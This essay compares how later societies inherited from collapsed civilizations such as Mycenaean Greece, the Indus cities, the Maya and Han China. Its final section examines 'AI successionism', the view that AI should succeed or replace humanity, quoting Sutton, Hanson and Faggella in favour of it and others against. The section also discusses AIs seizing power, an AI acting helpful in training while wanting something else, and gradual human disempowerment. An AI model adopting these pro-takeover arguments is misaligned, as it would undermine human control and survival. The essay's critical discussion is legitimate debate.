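Officials at Pylos sent gifts to Zeus and Poseidon while their palace was still standing. This undermines Toynbee's charge of parricide, which rested on his belief that the gods of Olympus had arrived with the barbarians. The classical Greeks spoke the language of the society that collapsed around 1200 BC and worshipped many of its gods. A religion connected the two societies, but it was the old public religion of the palaces, and Toynbee had been looking for a new one that the alienated had created.

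The charge might still apply to the earlier Greek speakers who took control of Knossos in Crete, probably around 1450 BC, and whose language gradually replaced the Cretan one. But they adapted Linear B from a Cretan script, painted their walls in the Cretan manner and made offerings to Cretan deities. They resemble the Germanic kings who took over Roman provinces more than they resemble Toynbee's parricides. Nobody can yet understand the older Cretan script, Linear A, so we don't know how much of the Minoans' religion the Greeks kept.

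Spengler could reply that only the names of the gods had survived. A list that allots a jar of honey to a god doesn't show what the worshippers believed, and some words changed their meaning. In the tablets, the *wanax* ruled from the palace and a *qa-si-re-u* was a local official who might supervise bronze workers. By later Greek, *qa-si-re-u* had become *basileus*, meaning "king", and *wanax* survived mainly as a title for gods and heroes. The change makes sense if the palace rulers disappeared while the local headmen remained. It also fits Sims's view that recovery depends on what local leaders could already do.

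Oral poets preserved some memories of the Mycenaean world after its collapse. The *Iliad* describes a Mycenaean type of helmet, covered in boars' tusks, that went out of use centuries before Homer. The poem's heroes also own chariots, but they mostly ride them to the battle and then get down to fight, perhaps because the poets no longer knew how armies had used them.

Greece had no template for rebuilding. Nobody could read the palace accounts, and the new city states had councils and assemblies in place of palace clerks. From the eighth century BC, many Greeks left offerings at Mycenaean tombs to honour an age they knew mainly from songs. This partly fits Bronson's stimulus model, in which people rebuild from little more than a rumour of the earlier state, but the Greeks had also kept their language and gods.

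Ian Morris, another contributor to *After Collapse*, traced Greek history from 1500 to 500 BC with ten indices, including large settlements, monuments, written records, long-distance trade and living standards. These are good measures of whether complexity returned, but they can't show whether the later society inherited anything from the earlier one, because Greece would have scored just as well if foreigners had resettled it and built the same towns.

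### Eight societies after 1200 BC

The crisis that ended the Mycenaean palaces affected most of the eastern Mediterranean. *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), by the archaeologist Eric Cline, compares how the region's societies fared. StrategyPage's review of the book lists eight societies: the Assyrians, the Babylonians, the Egyptians, the Hittites, the Cypriots, the Mycenaeans together with the Minoans, the central Canaanites (who became the Phoenicians), and the southern Canaanites (who included the Hebrews).

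In *Resilience and Rebirth*, an excerpt from his book's conclusions, Cline (2024) sorted societies by how well they came through the Late Bronze Age collapse. The Phoenicians and Cypriots transformed themselves, the Assyrians and Babylonians were resilient, and the Hittites and Mycenaeans collapsed almost completely. According to Audioboom's notes to an interview with him, he borrowed his categories from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He thought the Nile, the Tigris and the Euphrates had helped Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia survive, whereas the Hittites had no such river.

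Cline used these results against the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt, who had claimed that ancient civilizations do not collapse, if collapse means the complete end of both a political system and its wider civilization. Cline answered that this had happened to the Hittites and the Mycenaeans, though he granted that the names of the Greek gods had survived. He is right about the political systems, but his claim about the wider civilization is harder to accept because he himself, according to Science News' *After 1177 BC*, traced later Greek pottery, burials and houses back to Mycenaean practice. Some Hittite traditions also survived. A branch of the royal family kept ruling at Carchemish in Syria, where people carved inscriptions in one of the empire's scripts until the Assyrians annexed the city in 717 BC.

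How well a society survives a collapse is a poor guide to how much it leaves to others. The Phoenicians came through the Late Bronze Age collapse better than almost anyone, yet nearly all their literature is lost. Their alphabet survived because other peoples adopted it. Mycenaean government ended completely, but Greek is still spoken. The later Greeks owed their recovery to both societies, since they kept their language and gods from Mycenae and learned to write from the Phoenicians. Toynbee's image of parent and child civilizations does not account for this kind of inheritance from a neighbour.

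### The Indus cities and later India

From about 2600 BC, people in what are now Pakistan and north-west India built large cities of baked brick, including Mohenjo-daro and Harappa. The houses had covered drains, and traders throughout the region used the same system of stone weights. From about 1900 BC people left the cities for villages, many of them further east towards the Ganges. Over the next few centuries, the weights, the carved seals and the script on them went out of use. Large towns appeared again around 600 BC, on the Ganges plain. The first Indian writing that we can both read and date securely is in the edicts of the emperor Ashoka, from the third century BC. That leaves roughly 1,300 years without cities and 1,600 without readable writing.

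Archaeologists once blamed Aryan invaders for the fall of the Indus cities. In 1947 Mortimer Wheeler argued that unburied skeletons at Mohenjo-daro were victims of a massacre, but later examination showed that they came from different periods and that very few had potentially fatal wounds. Most specialists now give more weight to a weaker monsoon and changing rivers. DNA studies published in 2019 indicate that people with ancestry from the Eurasian steppe reached the region between about 2000 and 1500 BC, when the cities were already in decline. They mixed with the descendants of the Indus people, who are the largest source of ancestry for most South Asians today.

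Much of the population therefore stayed, but it is difficult to say what else survived. The newcomers probably brought an early form of Sanskrit. The oldest Sanskrit hymns contain some farming words, including one for the plough, that have no relatives in the European or Iranian languages. Many linguists think the newcomers learned these words from local farmers. Bead makers also kept some of the old techniques. But John Marshall's claim that a horned figure on one seal was an early form of the god Shiva remains a guess based on the image, because nobody can read the signs beside it.

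Later Indian writers did not mention the Indus cities, which excavators identified only in the 1920s. Indians nonetheless inherited at least their ancestry, and probably some crafts, from the people they had forgotten, unlike medieval Germans, who claimed Trojan ancestors but had inherited nothing from them. In 1961 Toynbee made the Indus civilization the parent of the Indic one, largely because they were in the same place. No church or other institution is known to have connected the two. The Indic civilization can fairly be called a successor, but there is very little evidence that it was affiliated in Toynbee's sense.

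### The Maya: kings ended, people did not

Maya kings in the southern lowlands, mostly in what is now northern Guatemala, recorded their reigns on stone monuments using the Long Count, a calendar that counts days from a starting point in 3114 BC. From the later eighth century AD, one royal court after another stopped putting up monuments, and the last known monument with a Long Count date is from 909. Most of the large southern cities emptied, and forest covered them.

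Joel Palka excavated ordinary houses as well as monuments at Dos Pilas, one of the first Maya cities to fail. According to the University of Utah Press's description of his book, he attributes the collapse to the breakdown of elite networks rather than to drought or economic decline alone. If he is right, the networks that commissioned the monuments failed first, which helps explain why the collapse looks so complete to anyone who relies on inscriptions.

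Further north, Chichén Itzá grew powerful as the southern courts failed, and Mayapán followed it. Scribes there continued to write in the same script, in bark-paper books, until the Spanish conquest. In 1562 the friar Diego de Landa burned many of these books, and only four are known to survive. By then Maya authors had begun to write their own languages in Latin letters. In one of their works, the *Popol Vuh*, twin heroes outwit the lords of the underworld. Painters had shown episodes from the same story on pots about eight hundred years earlier. Several million people still speak Mayan languages, and some communities in the Guatemalan highlands keep the old 260-day ritual calendar.

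*Kax and kol* (Dunning, Beach and Luzzadder-Beach, 2012) treats the famous Maya collapse as one of several episodes of population loss and cultural change, and the chapter *Collapses and Renascences* counts it as one of several collapses and rebirths over 2,600 years. El Mirador, for example, a city with some of the largest Maya pyramids, had lost most of its people by about AD 150, before the Classic kings reached their peak. The north had been Maya all along, so this evidence favours Toynbee's 1961 list, which merged the Maya with their supposed successors.

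*Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, is a collection by archaeologists and historians who disagreed with Jared Diamond's popular book *Collapse*. McAnany and Yoffee argued that the word "collapse" draws attention to fallen governments and away from the people who adapted and stayed, and that describing a people as vanished wrongs their living descendants. In the subtitle of their chapter on the Maya (as listed by Schweitzer Online), McAnany and Tomás Gallareta Negrón accuse other writers of "retrofitting 21st century woes" on the eighth century.

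They are right about survival, but their argument can be taken too far. Cline objects that historians who speak only of transformation play down the suffering of those who lived through the collapse. If a farmer's town starved, it would have been little comfort to him that his great-grandchildren might speak his language in a village a hundred miles away. For questions of inheritance, we need to recognize both that the southern lowlands collapsed and that the Maya survived.

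### Did China recover or begin again?

Rebels rose against the Han dynasty in AD 184, and within about five years rival generals controlled the capital, Luoyang. The last Han emperor kept his title, without power, until 220. The Jin dynasty reunited the country in 280 but soon lost control of the north. In 311 a largely Xiongnu army, whose leaders were descended from steppe nomads, sacked Luoyang. Different dynasties then ruled north and south until the Sui conquered the south in 589. The Tang replaced the Sui in 618 and ruled for nearly three centuries.

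Chinese officials counted about 56 million people in 157, 16 million in 280 and 46 million in 609. War, hunger and disease certainly killed a great many people between the first two counts, but the drop of 40 million also includes many who had fled or had put themselves under landowners who kept them off the tax registers. The figures therefore measure the state's control over its subjects better than they measure population.

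Historians who think that a second civilization began here have a serious case. Foreign conquerors founded many of the northern dynasties, and the economic centre was shifting towards the Yangzi. Buddhism, which came from India and had few followers under the Han, became a religion of court and village, and its monasteries owned land and educated people. Toynbee concluded from similar changes in the Roman West that one civilization had died and another had been born, and at first he said the same of China.

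Most of what a Chinese government needed, however, never went out of use. Scholars kept using the same script and studying the same classics. Lawyers in each dynasty drafted their code by revising earlier ones, from the Han to the Tang code of 653. Conquerors adopted the model too. In the 490s the emperor Xiaowen, whose family were Xianbei from the northern steppe, moved his capital to Luoyang, forbade younger officials to speak Xianbei at court and gave his own clan a Chinese surname. Though not descended from the Han emperors, he could have their histories read to him and employ families who had served similar governments for generations.

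This is why Bronson called China the classic case of template regeneration. He wrote that Chinese leaders had rebuilt a system much like one that had ended "a century or two before". Rebuilding took longer after the Han, and the Sui reunified China nearly three centuries after the sack of Luoyang. The template lasted that long because smaller states in both the north and the south kept using it.

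Buddhism also helped the new empire. From 601 the first Sui emperor sent Buddhist relics to shrines across the country, in imitation of Ashoka, whom the Chinese knew through translated legends. He took his administration from well-documented Chinese practice and part of his image as a ruler from a half-legendary Indian king, so his reign involved both of Bronson's processes.

On balance, Han and Tang China were one civilization that recovered and changed its religion. Literacy and administration shrank after the Han fell but did not lapse, whereas they did lapse over most of the former Roman West, and the Tang state would have looked very different without the Han. A historian who defines a civilization by its religion could still count the two as separate civilizations, but would then have to say that the Roman world ended when Constantine's successors made it Christian, while its armies,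 cities and taxes were still in place.

### Who gains from a collapse

Luke Kemp, who studies global risk, calls his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) a people's history of collapse. He replaces "civilization" with "Goliath", meaning a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. He argues that many ordinary people were better off after such systems fell, because they no longer paid taxes or worked for their rulers. According to The Tyee (2025), he claims that people in western Europe ate better and grew taller after Rome fell.

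This seems to contradict Ward-Perkins, who found that living standards fell for peasants as well as kings. The two findings may reflect different things, since height is evidence about food and disease, and tiles are evidence about trade. A family that stopped paying rent and tax in grain could eat more meat and milk, even if nobody nearby could supply it with roof tiles or good pottery.

Kemp warns that most people in the past were farmers or foragers who left few traces, and that those who wrote usually belonged to the class with the most to lose. His example is Egypt after the Old Kingdom, around 2181 to 2055 BC. The tomb inscription of Ankhtifi, a provincial governor, describes people eating their own children, but archaeologists have found little sign of mass starvation, and the graves of commoners became richer. Kemp also cites the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, a poem whose speaker complains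 that the poor now own tombs and beds. The poem is weak support because the only copy dates from the thirteenth century BC, and scholars disagree about when its author lived and whether it describes real events.

Kemp's cases suggest that what people keep after a state falls depends on their class. Ambitious rulers want the old titles, and The Tyee summarises Kemp as saying that someone always turns up who hopes to make Rome or China great again. Farmers keep their crops, speech and family customs, and usually have no reason to restore tax collection. Rulers' claims of descent dominate the record because rulers could pay scribes and builders, while what farmers passed on survives in languages and household customs.

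Sometimes no later state claims the old titles. Cahokia, near modern St Louis, had 10,000 to 15,000 people between about 1050 and 1100, with a priestly ruling class that practised human sacrifice. Within fifty years its population had halved, and within about another century people had abandoned the city and a wide area around it. Kemp contrasts this with Rome, which dozens of later states imitated, and says that local peoples kept no stories of Cahokia, as if they had chosen to forget it. That claim may be too strong, since the Osage count Cahokia's builders among their ancestors. Kemp also notes that much of the culture Cahokia pioneered continued in other communities for centuries. Rosen suggested the region as a possible example of collapse without regeneration, but added that the arrival of Europeans may have cut a recovery short.

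### What the databases can and cannot show

Several groups have tried to avoid the problem of picking cases by collecting many. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) recorded 168 crises, from prehistory to the industrial age, in one format that included consequences such as wars, epidemics and constitutional changes. They found that the outcomes did not correlate with one another and were largely unpredictable, and concluded that there is no typical crisis.

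Few of these crises were collapses. *What Factors Allow Societies to Survive a Crisis*, Jehn's discussion of an earlier version of the study, reports that about 5 per cent ended in some kind of collapse, while about half led to civil war. Five per cent of 168 is about eight cases. A SUERF article by some of the compilers is darker, saying that the vast majority brought massive loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or complete collapse. The two descriptions agree because civil war is by far the most common item on that list.

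Eight cases are too few to support a rule about what follows a collapse, and they are probably not a fair sample. The compilers identified about 250 crises but dropped those with too little information. A collapse that destroys writing is more likely to be dropped than a civil war, so the study probably misses some of the cases that matter most here. It also records crises within a society and does not follow the successor that may appear centuries later. It still casts some doubt on Toynbee and Spengler, who both expected societies to break down through a regular sequence of stages.

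*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) found that a state's risk of ending rises over its first two hundred years and then levels off, so a few last for millennia. The study covered 324 premodern states over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Kemp, who worked on the study, has his own list of more than three hundred states, in which the average lifespan is 326 years. The very largest empires averaged 155 years.

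These figures don't support a fixed lifespan like Spengler's thousand years, but they concern states, and he was writing about cultures. Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* defines a state as a set of central institutions that takes resources from the people of a territory and imposes rules on them. It counts each Chinese dynasty separately, including one that ruled for four years in the tenth century, so a change of dynasty counts as a death even if the script, the law and most of the officials stayed in place. Kemp says that most of these endings were not societal collapses. To test theories of succession, someone would need to record which carriers survived each collapse, when they lapsed and who used them next, and none of these studies does so.

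### Religion, descent and contact

So far, the evidence consists of individual cases. The table compares the four cases in this section by what connected the old society to the new.

| Collapse | What followed | Did writing lapse? | Role of religion | Who the successors were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mycenaean Greece, c. 1200 BC | City states by the eighth century BC | Yes, for about four centuries | Many of the same gods, without a church | Mostly descendants |
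| Indus cities, from c. 1900 BC | Ganges towns, c. 600 BC | Yes, for about sixteen centuries | Unknown | Descendants mixed with newcomers |
| Classic Maya, c. 760–910 | Northern cities, already growing | Not in the north | Old stories and rituals, without the southern kings | Descendants and close kin |
| Han China, 189–220 | Sui and Tang, from 589 | No | A new foreign religion beside the old rites | Descendants mixed with newcomers |

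None of the four cases fits Toynbee's pattern, in which a church produces the next civilization. A new religion spread between the old society and its successor only in China, where the script, the classics and the law would have passed on most of the inheritance without it. In Greece and among the Maya, the older religion partly survived, as one link among several. Rome remains the best example of the pattern, so Toynbee seems to have mistaken an unusual case for a general one.

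Population linked old and new societies more consistently than religion did. In all four cases, many of the survivors' descendants lived in the successor society, though often in a different place from their ancestors. Where newcomers took power, as in northern China and probably in India, they ruled people who had grown up in the old society, married them or traded with them. The newcomers to the medieval West, from Bavaria to Croatia, also joined it through people who already belonged to it.

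Surviving neighbours helped too. The Greeks learned the alphabet from the Phoenicians, and Chinese monks went to India for scriptures. Kemp points out in *'Self-termination is most likely'*, an interview about his book, that earlier collapses were regional. Wherever one society failed, others nearby were still literate, organised, or at least farming.

Every people in these cases that inherited a civilization either descended from it or had contact with someone who had known it. The closest thing to an exception is the recovery of dead languages from buried texts. Ventris, an Englishman, read palace accounts that nobody had understood for three thousand years, but he needed Greek, which people had never stopped speaking. Jean-François Champollion deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs in the 1820s using a bilingual inscription and Coptic, a late form of Egyptian that Egyptian Christians still used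 in their services. Scholars read Babylonian partly because it is related to Hebrew and Arabic, and then used Babylonian word lists to learn Sumerian. The Indus script has no known bilingual text and its language has no agreed living relative, and nobody can read it after a century of attempts.

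## The dispute over AI as humanity's successor

Machines could in principle learn a civilization from the people who belong to it, as the Franks did. Some computer scientists and economists go further and call artificial minds our descendants, and a few would be content for them to replace humanity. *Alignment and Succession*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, traces the name of this view, successionism, to the AI researcher Andrew Critch.

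The essay, which opposes successionism, distinguishes two versions of it. Control successionists think that AI systems should steer the future, whether or not people survive. Experiential successionists think that a universe with no people or other organic life could still be good, and perhaps better than ours, if the AIs in it had experiences. An argument for the first version may not support the second. For example, if AIs turned out to govern more honestly than politicians, that would be a reason to hand over some of the work of government, but not to accept extinction.

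### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He borrowed a theory from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who thought the first living things were crystals of clay. In this theory, the crystals used carbon compounds as tools until some of the compounds could reproduce by themselves and life no longer needed the clay. Moravec expected machines to take over from humans in the same way. Humans inherit both genes and culture, and culture has so far needed human bodies. Once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next. He also thought people might move their minds into machines.

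In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argued that AIs are "literally our descendants". He defined a person's "genes" as whatever parts of that person shape their behaviour and that of their descendants. By this definition, he said, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs a tendency to express things such as love, laughter, law and inquiry, and Hanson expected these AIs to pass this tendency on to the AIs they build. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, so he thought that fighting AIs because they seem strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

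Hanson's definition is plausible. Toynbee's Franks became Rome's heirs by conversion, and we call physicists heirs of Newton though they aren't related to him. But natural selection is no guide to what anyone should want, and people who use contraception are not making a mistake. The argument also depends on the AIs having the traits he lists, such as love and democracy, because they are our descendants only to the extent that they carry those traits. So Hanson can't reassure people who fear that AIs will lack these traits, because he assumes that AIs will have them.

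A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that the AIs would be descended from almost no one alive, and asked how most people would feel if a single family, of a different ethnicity and culture from their own, became the ancestors of everyone on Earth. Hanson could answer that AIs learn from the writing of millions of people. However, a few companies choose which writing to use and what behaviour to reward, so most people have little say in what the AIs learn.

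In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Andrea Sauchelli asks what "us" means in the warning that AI may kill us all, and why it could not include superintelligent AI systems. If it could, the death of every human being would not necessarily be the end of "us", but everyone now alive would still be dead, which is what most people who give the warning have in mind.

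Calling an AI a "descendant" hides another way biology matters. Human children are born with hunger, fear and a need for affection, whatever their parents teach them. They share many values with their parents without anyone having to work out how to pass them on. An AI starts with none of this and gets only what its training provides.

### Sutton's case for succession

The best-known scientist to welcome succession is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. The Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI* reports that he asked in a 2015 talk whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In July 2023, he said that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession". In a lecture in Singapore in June 2025, reported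 by NUS News in *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he called the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good".

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, drew out the reasoning. Sutton's argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation can act for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
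3. They will not stop at the human level and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced humans. He accepted that some versions of this future would be bad, but encouraged people to think positively. He sees a transition from replicators to things that intelligent beings design. Replicators, such as animals and plants, copy themselves without understanding how they work. He ranks this transition with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of four great stages of the universe.

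The first step is weaker than it looks, because states have restrained some technologies without a world government, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, also points out that AI exists for now only as information in hardware that people build and maintain. To exist without them, it would need robots to repair its machines, recycle their materials and mine new ones, and the whole system would have to adapt as the environment changed. So for now AI can take over only if people help it. Sutton could answer that somebody always will. That prediction is plausible, but people could still decide otherwise.

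Even if succession were certain, we would not have to welcome it, and Sutton's contrast between copying and designing does not make it more attractive. Engineers design the training process but do not write the resulting behaviour, which in reinforcement learning the program learns through training. Patel raised a similar worry about giving power so quickly to entities "we don't fully understand".

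Sutton and Patel also discussed whether AI would be very different from the next human generation. Sutton said that children always develop values their parents find strange, and that we should not feel entitled to control the future just because we were here first. Patel answered that kinship alone is not enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. He thought that parents should not plan their children's careers but should give them sound values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton asked whether any values are universal. Patel did not think so, but said that this had never stopped parents from giving their children a good education.

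Some people go further than Sutton and say they feel as distant from future humans as from machines. A reader who commented on *Alignment and Succession* cared no more about a human civilization ten thousand years from now than about an AI civilization, and expected neither to share present values. This may be a reasonable attitude to the year 12,000, but it has little bearing on a change that would replace people now living. Ordinary generations also overlap, with parents raising children who rarely kill them.

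### The Worthy Successor

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella is mainly concerned with whether a successor would deserve its position. He argues that the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer" to leave the future of life to it rather than to humanity. The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces this definition from a Wired report on his 2025 "Worthy Successor" symposium. About a hundred people attended, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025).

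Faggella held another symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences that September, which the journalist Sigal Samuel described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether we should stand in the way of a better torch. He thought it narrow to tie all our moral hopes to "23 chromosomes". He does not favour every kind of AI takeover, though. In an interview with the writer Robert Wright (2026), the two discussed succession scenarios to avoid.

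Others in the technology industry have made similar arguments. Samuel reports that in 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to a future in which digital minds take over. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, treats the growth of intelligence as the direction of the universe and writes that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

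*Alignment and Succession* criticises this reasoning with a story about a visitor who loves a forest. Someone offers the visitor plastic plants and drones that are greener and livelier than the real forest, and promises more of whatever the visitor names as good about it. The essay argues that people cannot list everything they value, so maximising the items on a list may destroy whatever it leaves out.

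The essay makes the same objection to scientific measures of value. Suppose value is complexity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits. By this measure, the most valuable universe would be pure noise. Faggella uses his own word, "potentia", for what a successor should increase. One commenter on the essay took "potentia" to mean the growth of richer forms of life that respect human individuality, and therefore thought the objection did not apply. But the vaguer the word, the harder it is to judge whether a particular AI deserves to succeed us.

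Another commenter thought the forest story was unfair, because a forest of plastic would obviously be worse. Loggers and an invasive fungus have already removed the largest trees from American forests, and better technology might one day produce woods with giant trees, climbable branches and no mosquitoes. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks nothing natural can be improved. But people would judge the new forest by walking in it, and if an AI replaced humanity, no people would be left to judge the result.

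Samuel argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". Successionists can accept this and reply that a conscious AI would be someone too. The claim that AIs would be worth more than humans therefore depends on whether AIs can have experiences, which nobody knows how to test reliably. Even if they can, the arrival of happier or wiser beings would not give humans a reason to die.

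In 2024 the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça made a more modest proposal, to create artificial successors as insurance against human extinction. Their argument requires only that the successors be better than nothing, even if they were no better than people. The insurance would be much less valuable if the successors felt nothing. It might also fail if a hostile AI destroyed humanity, the case that worries many researchers, because that AI would probably try to take the successors' computers too.

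### Knowledge without values

A guest at the New York symposium, a researcher at a large AI company, told Samuel that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because companies had trained AIs on human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Sutton similarly told Jacobin that "the light of humanity" and its understanding could continue "without meat humans". *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found four speakers who thought that AI could carry Earth's life beyond the planet, since human bodies are too fragile for interstellar travel. Two speakers argued that spreading life with AI reduces the risk of extinction. The paper also lists the argument that AI-led missions could store human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule. Machines carrying DNA might also bring humans back, so this plan does not require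 replacing humanity.

Sutton's own research weakens the argument from knowledge. In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles in February 2026, he said that today's AI learns from human data but future AI will learn from experience, which he thinks will be much more powerful. He therefore expects the text that makes today's systems seem human to matter less as they improve. An AI that worked out physics and strategy for itself would have little need for Homer, except perhaps as information about humans.

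A more fundamental objection is that a successor could know everything we know and care about none of it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value Is Fragile* (2009) that a future which lost even one important human value might contain almost nothing worthwhile. He compared this to dialling a telephone number with one wrong digit, which does not reach someone almost like the person you wanted. He also asked readers to imagine a mind with every human value except our dislike of boredom, which might find the best experience available and repeat it for ever.

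In a passage that Arc quotes, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares write that most of the things a mind could want do not involve happy, healthy people. They now also argue that an AI might act helpfully in training and still want something else. They compare this to humans, who ate mostly healthy food in the conditions in which they evolved but made sweets once they could make whatever food they liked.

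In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace replied to the claim that human values are fragile. Human faces are also complicated, she argued, and a small error makes a face look wrong. Programs had still learned to generate convincing faces from examples, so perhaps they can learn values the same way. This is a fair reason to doubt that complicated things are always lost in transfer. But people can check a face at a glance, and they cannot check how an AI will act in a situation that has never arisen. An AI could also learn what humans value without wanting it, as a novelist can describe a murderer's desires without sharing them.

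Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, argued in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018) that an AI that did not share humanity's aims might still have aims we would judge good on reflection. He called such an AI a good successor and thought it important to work out which systems would qualify. His standard allows a successor to differ greatly from us, but an AI could fail to meet it.

Hanson replies that human values are not stable either. In interview notes in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Faggella reports Hanson's warning that humanity is losing its capacity to adapt, and that the present world order will probably collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor. Hanson suggests that if human values will change beyond recognition anyway, the difference between AI and our biological descendants is smaller than people think. This is not a reason to relax about AI, because on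 Hanson's account someone who cares about the far future has reason to worry about both AI and changing human values.

*Eigenism* (2026) proposes another way to keep the two sides together. It treats identity as a matter of degree, so a person's self already extends into family and friends. If AIs formed their identities through a deep shared history with humans, they would protect us because losing us would mean losing part of themselves. Such AIs would be better than ones that obeyed only because they had to. But shared history does not reliably produce loyalty. In Toynbee's theory, new civilizations come from people who revolted against the society that formed them.

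### Losing control without a takeover

Most of these writers imagine AIs that either earn power or seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any AI rebelling or anyone choosing the outcome. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and beliefs spread only if people repeat them. If AI can replace people in these roles more cheaply, institutions lose a reason to look after them.

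In the economy, people's share of income falls, and firms produce more and more for one another and for their machines. In politics, a government that lives on taxes from AI companies no longer depends on its citizens' work, so it may treat them as some oil states do. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. In culture, AIs write much of what people see and increasingly talk to one another, so ideas can spread even if they harm people. Changes in one area speed up changes in the others. Companies use their wealth to influence laws, and persuasive machines make the results seem fair. A firm or country that refused to take part would fall behind its competitors.

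The argument resembles Toynbee's account of Athens in reverse. Athens gave political power to classes whose trade it needed, so a city that needed nobody's work might take that power back. The paper relies on such mechanisms and comparisons because nobody has seen a whole society go through this process. Its weakest point may be the assumption that people would keep so little of the gains. Citizens who owned shares in AI companies, or had loyal AI advisers, might keep considerable influence. But as one commenter on *Alignment and Succession* noted, some versions of gradual disempowerment violate nobody's property rights, so ownership might not be enough.

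Kulveit and Sutton largely agree about what is likely to happen if nothing intervenes, but Sutton thinks we should accept it with pride, while Kulveit thinks we should try to prevent it.

### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit returned to the subject in an October 2025 essay, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He argued that people who work on AI are under strain because they think of themselves as good but suspect that their work could end in disaster. An ideology that describes the disaster as a triumph relieves the strain. It can belittle humanity, present AI as a rightful heir, or declare the outcome inevitable so that nobody is responsible. Kulveit therefore expected such ideas to spread whether or not they were true.

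*Alignment and Succession* traces successionism to cultural causes. One is San Francisco, where driverless cars pass people living on the street. Another is a modern habit of trusting procedures more than judgment, which makes it easy to let a machine decide. A third is that mathematics can seem purer than the human world to people who are good at it, an attraction the writer admits to feeling. A more respectable cause is the example of reformers who fought for women's rights, racial equality and animal welfare. They widened the circle of beings who matter, and successionists see AI as the next step. The essay argues that one can admit AIs to the circle without expelling people from it.

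These explanations may be right, but they don't refute successionism, because a view can spread by comforting people and still be correct. Likewise, Hanson's explanation of opposition to successionism as an evolved fear of strangers doesn't show that the opposition is wrong.

It is also uncertain how far successionism has spread. Samuel writes that it is "not a fringe view", while *Alignment and Succession* describes its supporters as few but gaining influence. Samuel's evidence includes the guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the New York symposium. But their attendance does not show that they agreed with successionism, and one of the speakers rejected the symposium's premise.

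### Tools, partners and consent

That speaker was Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who told the symposium that AI could be "just a tool for us" and help humans flourish. Faggella introduced him as a brave man in a room where most people disagreed with him. Carson's position is the simplest alternative to succession, since the question of inheritance doesn't arise for a tool. It becomes harder to hold if AIs turn out to be conscious, because using them as tools might then wrong them. One commenter on *Alignment and Succession* asked what would follow if keeping humans in control caused enormous suffering to AI systems.

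Samuel opposes successionism, but she thinks its supporters are right to ask what our species should become. She finds the usual answer inadequate, including Pope Leo's call in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* to "remain profoundly human", because people have always changed themselves, beginning with a farmed diet that reshaped their jaws. She wants a new humanism for deciding which changes to accept. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position. In an interview on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, he suggested that a worthy successor could be a wiser civilization in which AI tools help people think more clearly. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, he examines Hanson's charge that people who warn about AI treat it as an alien enemy, and agrees that we should be wary of anyone, human or machine, who seeks control over the universe.

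The sides also disagree about consent, and arguments about descent or knowledge cannot settle that disagreement. Sutton told Patel it was very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed on people. This is hard to reconcile with his four steps. If nobody can decide for humanity, nobody can consent for it either, and a change that will happen whatever people want is not voluntary.

People can consent to an AI successor for themselves, but not for their neighbours. The commenter who imagined the better forest also imagined someone who comes to admire a wise, compassionate AI and would rather have it as an heir than any child they might have. If everyone freely made that choice, humanity could end without anyone being forced. But Kulveit and colleagues show how voluntary steps can lead to an outcome nobody agreed to, because firms that replace workers and lonely people who prefer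 a machine's company each decide only for themselves.

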